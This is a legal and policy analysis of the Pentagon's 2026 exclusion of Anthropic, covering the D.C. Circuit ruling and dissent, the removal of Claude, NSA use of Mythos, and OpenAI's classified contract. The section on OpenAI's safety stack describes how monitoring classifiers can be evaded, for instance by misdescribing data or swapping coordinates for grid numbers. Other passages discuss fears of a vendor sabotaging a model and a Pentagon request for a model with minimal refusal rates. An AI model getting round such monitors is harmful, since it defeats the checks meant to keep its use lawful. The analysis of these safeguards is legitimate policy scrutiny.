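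The best evidence for the majority's view is Hegseth's threat on February 24, which made a contract term the condition and came two days before Amodei publicly refused. The best evidence for Lin's view is Michael's memorandum, which expressly counts press statements as a source of risk. The refusal was probably enough to get Anthropic excluded from Pentagon work, and the publicity probably explains why officials went much further. If so, the majority was roughly right about the measure it reviewed and Lin was right about the boycott, but the two motives are hard to separate because the same officials put both into the same documents.

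### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have set the exclusion aside because Section 4713 did not authorize it. She therefore did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had punished speech.

Henderson first looked at the words around "manipulate" in Section 4713, which lists "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" before "or otherwise manipulate". Judges commonly read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Because the specific acts here are things a saboteur does, Henderson concluded that "manipulate" also means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

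She read the law's history as supporting her view, because it showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" getting into the government's supply chain. The majority had used the same rules of interpretation and reached the opposite conclusion. Frazier (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary while Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind supported a different reading.

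She next objected to what follows from the majority's definition. If control without deceit counts as manipulation, a contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable is certain to manipulate its product, because enforcing the restrictions is itself manipulation. The government could then designate a supplier because it dislikes the contract terms, without having to predict anything about the supplier's conduct.

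She then reasoned that any company replacing Anthropic would know it had to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a finding that it threatened national security. Henderson did not think Congress had meant to give the Pentagon such leverage in negotiations, and she concluded that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government opposes.

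The majority can answer the argument from the list by pointing out that Congress already had a definition that used "adversary" and "subvert", and chose broader words in 2018. Courts usually assume that a legislature means something by replacing a narrow term with a broad one. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, which fits this view of the two statutes. But "any person" can be broader than "an adversary" without including honest suppliers. Congress had good reason to cover criminal gangs, bribed engineers and companies spying for profit, which may not be adversaries of the United States in the usual sense but could secretly tamper with a product.

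Henderson's reading also gives effect to more of the statute's words. If any skillful control that blocks a function is a risk, Congress gained nothing by requiring that an unwanted function be introduced "maliciously", because introducing one innocently would be covered anyway. Her interpretation seems better, although the majority's is the law for now.

### Whether an open restriction can be manipulation

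A contract clause does not change how a product works. If a company sells the Pentagon a drone under a contract that prohibits flying it within five miles of a civilian airport, the drone can still fly there. If the company instead programs the drone to turn back at the five-mile line and says so on the first page of the manual, it controls how the drone operates and does so openly. Another company might hide the same limit in the software and let the pilot discover it in combat.

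Henderson would count only the hidden limit as manipulation. The majority's definition also covers the published one, because the maker has still arranged the drone's operation so that it does not allow a flight. The broader reading has some merit. A published limit would still stop a pilot who had to cross the line to save a convoy, and the law exists to keep military systems working. The America First Policy Institute made a similar argument for the government, saying that a vendor's power to "withhold, alter, or condition access" can create operational risk even without any intent to sabotage.

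The Pentagon can plan for a limit it knows about. It can buy a different drone, or demand one without the restriction and reject any delivered with it. Ordinary purchasing rules handle disclosed defects well enough but concealed ones badly, which is a good reason for Congress to have created a special power against concealed defects. *D.C. Circuit Review*, published on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, made a related point after the May argument, observing that the Pentagon had turned to a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through normal channels.

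Like the clause about airports, Anthropic's two disputed restrictions existed only as written terms. The majority connected them to manipulation through Claude's training, treating Anthropic's insistence on the terms as a reason to expect that future versions would refuse work the Pentagon considered permitted. A court can make that prediction about conduct without judging the company's motives, but doing so still means inferring what a company might build later from what it openly asked for.

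The definition also does little to distinguish between suppliers. Every major developer trains its models to decline some requests, so all of them "manipulate" in the majority's sense. The others have avoided designation because an exclusion must be necessary and because the Pentagon has chosen not to exclude them. Since the majority reviewed necessity with great deference, the other developers' protection depends mostly on the Pentagon's choice.

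A restriction can count as a risk of manipulation under the September ruling, at least when the supplier also trains limits into its product and the Pentagon can point to past refusals. It should not count merely because the supplier insists on it. The government has a legitimate interest in avoiding such a supplier and can protect that interest by refusing to buy.

### Outside supporters

According to the list in the opinion, fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, and 149 former judges. The American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, a taxpayers' group, Catholic moral theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity also supported the company. Many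 of these people have spent their careers defending the Pentagon's authority, so hostility to the military does not explain their position.

The trade groups had the most direct interest. TechNet and its co-signers told the D.C. Circuit that the finding was a pretext in a dispute over contract terms and that the Pentagon had skipped the procedure Congress set. In California, industry groups described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships, and member companies with no guidance on what to do about products built with Claude's help. One of TechNet's co-signers, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has since criticized the September ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that a safeguard against malicious foreign espionage could now be used to coerce suppliers.

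### The rehearing petition

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider the case or the full court to rehear it (rehearing en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the petition, which argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors with no evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also renews its complaint about the missing notice and contends that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own cases and Lin's ruling. The conflict with Lin's ruling is the least useful of these arguments, because a trial court in California does not bind the D.C. Circuit and Katsas had explained why the two statutes could produce different results.

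The court had not ruled on the petition by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. But three cases are a small sample, and courts of appeals turn down most such petitions. A rehearing would not by itself lift the exclusion; Anthropic would have to win, or persuade the full court to grant the suspension that the panel refused in April.

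### What another developer risks by refusing a term

A smaller developer's model might run inside products that two prime contractors sell to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon asks for an any-lawful-use clause when the contracts come up for renewal and the developer refuses, both rulings allow the Pentagon to buy elsewhere. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may also be able to designate the developer under Section 4713 and bar the two contractors from using the model in their Pentagon work.

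The developer could challenge the designation only in the D.C. Circuit, where its good faith would be no defense under the statute. It would probably remain excluded while the case was pending. Even on an expedited schedule, Anthropic's case took 200 days from petition to judgment, longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had set for removing Claude. A company with a few large customers might fail before the court ruled.

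The developer has arguments that Anthropic lacked. The majority relied on earlier refusals of government tasks and on a dispute over a military operation. A company with no history of either could argue that the Pentagon had no basis for its prediction. If the Pentagon used Section 3252 instead, the developer could cite Lin's ruling, and the D.C. Circuit's "no quarrel" remark would help it outside California.

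The decisions on speech give developers confusing incentives. In California, Anthropic's claim was strong because it had argued its position publicly and officials had attacked it for doing so. A developer that refused the same clause in a private email would have little evidence of retaliation. In the D.C. Circuit, publicity did not help Anthropic because the court attributed the exclusion to the refusal itself. A developer worried about both courts would benefit from keeping its general advocacy separate from its contract talks, but that is difficult when the public debate is about the term under negotiation.

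The September ruling also makes it riskier for AI developers to be open about their models, because the majority drew on Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude. Lawyers for other developers may now advise them to publish less about what their models refuse to do. The Pentagon would then know less about the limits built into the models it buys, even though its stated fear is of undisclosed limits.

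## Removing Claude from the Pentagon while other agencies used Mythos

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it had to remove a model that it was using in a war. The military kept using Claude for about seven months after Hegseth's announcement. Over the same period, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model. Officials said the contract being prepared for that work did not include the any-lawful-use clause.

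### The threat to compel service

The two penalties Hegseth threatened on February 24 are hard to reconcile. A designation would exclude Anthropic as a supplier, while the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, would force it to keep supplying Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it. The government could answer that a supplier can be both, since a company can do more harm when the military relies on it more, but that doesn't explain why Hegseth treated excluding the company and compelling it as alternative responses to the same refusal.

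Hegseth chose the designation, so no court had to decide whether the Act would have given him what he wanted. The Act's best-known power lets the president require a company to accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of its other work. If Anthropic had too few computers to serve both the Pentagon and its commercial customers, the government could have required it to serve the Pentagon first. Anyone who willfully disobeys such an order risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

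But the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms, not priority over other customers. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, because all its customers accept some version of it. The government could reply that the phrase covers matters such as price and delivery, and that the Act separately lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government's argument is serious, but a court might hesitate to let it use a power designed for rationing scarce goods to rewrite a license.

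The strength of the government's position would also depend on what it ordered. An order to train a new Claude without refusals would be much harder to defend than an order to drop the two contractual restrictions, which takes no engineering. The Commerce rules let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic would probably claim that the First Amendment protects its choices about how the model behaves. Such an order would also have been a strange remedy for the risk Michael described, because if he really feared that Anthropic would sabotage a model, he had good reason not to make its engineers build one against their will.

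### Six more months from an excluded supplier

In the post announcing the designation, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for no more than six months, to allow a "seamless transition" to another supplier. Trump had just threatened the company with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful. Neither man named a law or contract clause requiring Anthropic to keep working for the government after being publicly dismissed.

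Nobody had to test whether the order was enforceable, because Anthropic had already offered to do most of what the order required. During the negotiations, Amodei told Michael more than once that the company would help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if the Pentagon wanted a different vendor, and he repeated the offer publicly the day before the deadline. The Pentagon wanted a gradual exit too. In mid-February, a senior official told Axios that if the government cut ties, there would "have to be an orderly replacement".

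The phaseout is evidence against the view, which some defense officials still held in April, that Anthropic's conduct proved it could not be trusted to be there when the military needed it. There is no public sign that Anthropic withheld service, even though it had lost the Pentagon as a customer and was suing it, which is when a supplier might be most tempted to walk away. Trump's threat may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but Amodei made his offers before the threat. Anthropic also had little to withhold, since the copies of Claude on military networks ran without its involvement.

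On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks". The instruction also covered the lists and marketplaces through which the Pentagon buys technology, and applied to all current and future contracts with defense companies.

### Claude in Maven during the Iran war

The Pentagon's most sensitive known use of Claude was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Days after the designation, McNamee in Capital Brief cited a *Washington Post* report that Maven, which included Claude, was using classified data to suggest and rank targets for the US campaign in Iran. Two sources told the *Post* that the military would keep using Claude until it could phase in a replacement. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s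 Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the Pentagon had also used the model in the war after the ban.

None of this means Claude fired weapons. Scientific American described its role as summarizing information, which Anthropic's terms allowed as long as people made the decisions to strike. The Pentagon has not explained exactly how it used AI to find targets in Iran.

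At least one service gave up Claude quickly. On March 20, Marine Corps Colonel Arlon Smith said that the Marines would not use it in Maven, citing the department's new guidance (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). He was speaking about future use, so the Marines may have had little to remove.

It was consistent for the Pentagon to use Claude in a war while considering Anthropic a likely saboteur if it feared only new versions of the model. The copy already in Maven could not change, and removing it mid-campaign would have carried its own dangers, so keeping it while looking for a substitute was a sensible way to manage the risk. This explanation does not fit Michael's original warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, because on that theory the Iran war was the worst time to keep using it.

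### Moving classified work to other models

Replacing a model on a classified network takes much longer than switching chatbots at home. Staff have to remove each connection between Claude and other software separately, and the replacement must pass security reviews before it handles classified data. Scientific American reported that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Users also have to adjust because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, so an analyst who has learned when to doubt Claude must learn when to doubt its replacement.

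In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The California ruling of August 27 did not stop the work. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that a week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors.

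The September 1 deadline passed before the Pentagon had finished removing Claude. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

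On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude, but the BBC's report came 34 days after the 180-day deadline. The summary says the military had used Claude in Maven, among other places, but if Michael was right, Maven did not delay the final stage. He did not identify the systems that made up the last tenth.

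Michael gave no cost for the migration. He said the change had "been great", that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and that they found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the fight against Anthropic and offered no test results, so his account warrants some caution. The comparison may also have been uneven, because he specified newer versions of ChatGPT but did not say which version of Claude users were comparing them with.

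Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. This isn't a fair test of the models either, because the official mostly blamed GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email.

Michael also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. His main concern was a supplier falling behind its rivals, but his point applies equally to a supplier that refuses a contract term. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough that it needed seven months to replace it and kept using it in a war, but Anthropic could not dictate terms because three other developers could supply models. If a second model had already been approved and connected, the Pentagon could have left sooner and might have had less reason to threaten compulsion.

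### Mythos reaches the NSA

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the government wanted a new Anthropic product, Mythos Preview. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. The company also spent substantial resources securing critical software, at no charge to its national-security customers.

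Anthropic limited Mythos to around 40 organizations and named only 12. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on April 19, cites a source who said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. NASA also began deploying Mythos around then, and the White House budget office started writing procedures for other agencies to deploy it. On April 17, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources told Axios that the next steps would concern departments other than the Pentagon. However, the Pentagon oversees the NSA, and one source said Mythos was in wider use within the department.

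The NSA quickly expanded its work with Mythos. It first looked for weaknesses in its own systems and then tested Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. By early June, the *Financial Times* was reporting that the agency was using the model for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (as cited in Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). But TechRepublic said it was unclear whether Mythos had played a part in live operations. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described tests of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks.

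The adoption of Mythos is harder to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic than the slow removal of Claude. Government lawyers had told the California court that they feared a poisoned new version. Mythos was a new model from the same company, and the NSA used it on some of the country's most sensitive systems. A sabotaged model could overlook a flaw in those systems and leave it open to attackers. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence explaining why it would collaborate on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

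### The terms Anthropic kept

The full terms of the NSA's access are not public. The best account comes from unnamed US officials in a New York Times article, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). In May they said that Wiles had authorized the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model despite the designation, and that the two sides were finalizing a classified contract. The contract did not contain the any-lawful-use language and would include an exception to ensure that the agency did not use the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted it to serve as a template for other companies.

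The officials were describing an unfinished contract, so the final wording could differ. They also did not say whether Anthropic would have the right to audit use or cut off access, or whether the contract would include its limit on autonomous weapons. The engineers inside the NSA may give the company some practical knowledge of how the agency uses Mythos, but they are there to help the agency, so their presence does not replace an audit right.

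The wording of the exception for Americans' data could matter a great deal. US law lets the NSA keep and search some Americans' communications that it collects while targeting foreigners abroad. A contract that barred Mythos from all that material would be stricter than the law. Read literally, it might stop the model from scanning a Pentagon mail server, which is full of messages written by Americans. The parties probably meant to prohibit intelligence analysis of Americans and to allow security testing, but only the text of the contract could confirm this.

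### The government's own cutoff

A White House order led to the NSA losing access to an Anthropic model in 2026. The order, issued on June 12, prohibited foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to PBS, it followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending both models for all users, and it did so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

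A week later, some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos. One source told Defense One (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026) that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, also lost the model. A US official explained that the red teams' authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing.

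Neither explanation makes clear whether Anthropic shut off a service it hosted or the analysts lost permission to use a copy on the agency's own machines. In either case, an agency whose access depends on a developer's general release program can lose it for reasons unrelated to its own work. A separate contract should protect the NSA better, even if it also restricts what the agency may do. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organizations, according to Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). It is unclear whether the NSA's analysts regained access at that time.

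### Whether need explains the exception

One explanation for the NSA's arrangement is that the government will tolerate a developer's limits when it needs the model badly enough. In the spring the agency had few substitutes. The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which were in short supply on classified networks, while Mythos could also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA. The White House had approved a $9 billion request for more computing capacity, but the request still needed Congress's approval. The White House was moving another $800 million to get some of the capacity sooner. Even once funded, the data centers would take time to build.

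Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official replied that Warner had misunderstood and that the director was describing an authorized test of internal networks.

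Alternatively, the NSA's work may never have involved the disputed uses. That fits the first weeks, when the agency was reportedly scanning its own systems. Later reports of offensive work don't rule this out, because Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations.

This explanation works for autonomous weapons, since hacking a server does not require a model to choose whom to kill. It works less well for surveillance, because the NSA's main work includes intercepting communications, so a ban on using a model on Americans' data matters more there than in most military offices. If the exception had been irrelevant, the officials would have had little reason to negotiate it or recommend it to other companies.

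Still, the limits may have made little difference to the agency. The officials said the NSA and CIA were comfortable with them because the law already prohibits the agencies from gathering intelligence in the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans overseas. The White House did not think intelligence agencies needed the any-lawful-use clause, while Pentagon officials insisted that the military did. The two parts of the government disagreed about how much freedom each customer needed, rather than applying one policy inconsistently, and Wiles had the authority to make an exception.

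The White House probably made an exception for a company the Pentagon had excluded out of need, and the NSA could accept the surveillance limit because of existing law. Neither reason gives Anthropic much basis to expect the Pentagon to accept a limit on autonomous weapons. The NSA's need may also shrink as its networks get newer chips and it can run rival models. If the NSA still keeps the limit on Americans' data at that point, that will be better evidence that the government accepts the limit itself.

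## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

On February 27, 2026, a few hours after Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the any-lawful-use clause that Anthropic had refused, and told the public that it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted on February 28 and updated on March 2, lists three "red lines": the company's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

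The red lines are OpenAI's own summary. The post also quotes part of the contract, and the quoted terms are narrower. OpenAI adds its own controls by running the models only in the cloud, involving its cleared staff, and operating a "safety stack", its name for the filters, monitors and other safeguards that run alongside the models.

### The published terms

The first seven terms below date from February 28, and the last three from March 2.

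| Term | Does it add a prohibition? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | No. It grants permission, although the undefined "protocols" might give OpenAI's safeguards some standing. |
| No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No. It applies only where another rule already requires control. |
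| No use to make other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No, for the same reason. |
| Testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under Directive 3000.09 | No. It repeats Pentagon policy, though it cites a dated version. |
| Intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 (the main presidential order on intelligence) and Pentagon directives | No. These rules bind the Pentagon anyway. |
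| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Barely. Monitoring under any legal constraint would seem to pass. |
| No domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit | No. The Act already limits the military's role in policing. |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Possibly. The opening phrase may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. |
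| The Pentagon understands this limit to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through purchased personal data | Probably. The government considers much analysis of purchased data lawful. |
| No use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Yes, if it is in the contract. OpenAI writes that the Pentagon "affirmed" it, but quotes no clause. |

Repeating a law in a contract can still be useful. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally couldn't sue over violations of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement. But the February terms leave the Pentagon free to do almost anything that the law and its own policies allow. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and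 Versweyveld, 2026) quotes several lawyers who read the terms this way. It also quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who called most of what follows the any-lawful-use clause "window dressing".

The most serious gap in the February text concerned purchased data. Axios noted that the text mentioned only "private information", which left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers open to use. Amodei had raised the same problem with Michael. After a weekend of criticism, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract. TechRadar quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceding that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered". When OpenAI announced the new wording, the two sides had agreed on it but not formally signed it.

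### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The weapons terms depend on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The version that the contract cites, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive allows such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that phrase when it revised the directive in 2023, according to CNAS (2023), a defense think tank. A commander could exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, and the weapon could then pick individual vehicles on its own.

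Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three who approve development. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended, and that the Pentagon has planned or completed realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

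Some weapons do not need this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

The contract's weapons clause is much weaker than it looks. It applies where policy "requires human control", but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise in advance. Once a weapon has passed its reviews, the Pentagon can argue that no policy requires further human control, in which case the clause prohibits nothing. OpenAI's public red line against directing autonomous weapons has no such exception.

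### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

Intelligence lawyers distinguish between collecting information on a chosen target and incidental collection, which is picking up other people's information in the process. An agency that buys a worldwide file of phone locations to find foreign fighters expects to receive Americans' records too. But it doesn't buy the file to get those records, so it could argue that any surveillance of those Americans was neither intentional nor deliberate.

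*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of those users were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was "the get out of jail free card" (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026).

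The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching records it already holds. The March language partly addresses this by covering the "use" of purchased data and adding the words "tracking" and "monitoring". An analyst who asks the model where a named American slept each night last month is deliberately tracking an American, and the clause seems to forbid that wherever the data came from. The clause is harder to apply when the analyst is looking for someone else. If a counterintelligence team runs 200,000 people's phone locations through the model to find one foreign spy, it hasn't set out to track the Americans among them, but the model has still traced their movements.

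Tillipman reads "consistent with applicable laws" as leaving the Pentagon to interpret the ban. OpenAI has a good answer in the second March sentence, which records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers purchased data. The Pentagon would therefore have trouble arguing later that a purchase fell outside the ban simply because it was legal.

OpenAI's public defense was weaker than this text. A user on X asked Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, whether the contract let the Pentagon analyze commercially available data at scale. She replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report on purchases of such data and to the Defense Intelligence Agency's use of purchased phone locations, which the agency's lawyers had approved. If OpenAI believed the law already forbade the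 practice, it had little reason to bargain hard over the wording of a ban.

### What the safety stack can detect and block

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack and will not supply "guardrails off" models. It also says that running the service in the cloud lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. By contrast, it says, other developers have reduced their safeguards for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The comparison is fair to the extent that Claude Gov's monitor could not block requests and sent no scores to Anthropic.

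Amodei wrote in an internal memo, leaked in early March, that such safeguards are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, according to The Decoder. He argued that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human will review its answer, whether the people in a dataset are Americans, or how the customer obtained the data. A user can often get around a refusal by misdescribing the data. Fortune reported that Amodei apologized for the memo, which had annoyed even some of Anthropic's sympathizers. His percentages are a guess, but his technical argument is sound and also applies to classifiers.

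An office might upload a table of phone identifiers, times and coordinates and ask where each phone is overnight. If the coordinates are in Ohio, a classifier can recognize that the job concerns people in the United States and block it. It can't determine whether those people are citizens, whether a judge approved the search, or whether the phones belong to soldiers in a training exercise. If someone first replaces the coordinates with arbitrary grid numbers, the classifier can't identify the country.

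Use in weapons can be similarly hard to detect. A request for code that lets a drone attack without an operator is fairly easy to spot, but a request to find trucks in a photograph looks the same whether an analyst will study the answer or a program will send it straight to a missile.

False alarms limit how strictly OpenAI can set the filters. Suppose military users send a million requests a day, of which 100 break the contract. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other requests would raise about 10,000 alerts, of which only 90 would be real. Blocking every flagged request would cause thousands of lawful tasks to fail each day. If human reviewers checked the alerts, OpenAI would need a large staff with security clearances, and most of the reviews would come after the user had received the answer.

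OpenAI's cleared engineers can supply some of the context that a classifier lacks. An engineer working beside a targeting team might learn that the trucks' coordinates go directly to a weapon. But the engineers would face the same obstacles as an outside auditor, since the Pentagon controls their access and secrecy rules limit what they can tell OpenAI's executives. The published terms do not specify which logs the engineers may read or whom they may tell. Altman also told employees at an all-hands meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

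The safeguards could probably stop crude violations and make systematic ones take more work. But they cover only OpenAI's service, so an office whose request is blocked can take the task to another company's model. "Independently verify" overstates what the safeguards can do about surveillance, because whether a search breaks the contract often depends on facts that are not in the request.

### The contract papers released in September

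More of the contract became public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes over 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One, an amended OpenAI contract dated February 27, provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The engineers' stated job is to help government employees install and use the system, which is different from inspecting how they use it.

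The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. Its title fits OpenAI's account, so it may contain the terms on the safety stack. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so the comparison shows little. The amendment is dated February 27, so it can't show whether the parties signed the surveillance language announced on March 2. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

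*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that another released document contained a clause seeking a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the Pentagon had proposed this language in a draft, that the company had rejected it, and that the final agreement left it out. The request had covered only final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, shows that OpenAI agreed that day to some version of the amendment.

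Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse requests, whereas a government lawyer later told Judge Lin that the Pentagon had never asked Anthropic for a special model. If OpenAI did reject the clause and still won the classified work, the Pentagon was more flexible about refusals in private than Hegseth's January memorandum suggests.

### Whether OpenAI could terminate for breach

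OpenAI writes that, "as with any contract", it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms. The comparison is wrong, because the standard federal clauses generally require a contractor to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI may still have the right it claims, because the February 27 document is one of a series of amendments to its 2025 prototype agreement, an "other transaction" in which the parties could have negotiated such a right.

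None of the published language gives OpenAI the right to terminate the agreement if the Pentagon violates it. Tillipman notes that such a right would also depend on undisclosed provisions for notice, dispute resolution, and "cure", meaning time for the Pentagon to correct a violation. OpenAI would then have to establish a violation under terms whose meaning depends largely on laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets.

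If OpenAI did have the right, it could exercise it faster than Anthropic could have, because OpenAI says it runs the service. But the D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes doing so riskier, because a developer that updates a filter to block a lawful task fits the majority's definition of manipulation better than Anthropic did. OpenAI's best protection would be a clause expressly allowing its safeguards to block requests.

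### Whether today's laws and policies stay binding

OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that OpenAI's systems must therefore stay within current standards even if the rules change. Mulligan said on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording doesn't fix the law at a certain date. Courts ordinarily read "lawful" as referring to the law in force when a party acts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a case about failing savings banks, the Supreme Court read contracts requiring compliance with "all applicable" statutes as covering later laws too. Parties that want to fix the law at a certain date normally write a "freezing clause", and the published text doesn't contain one.

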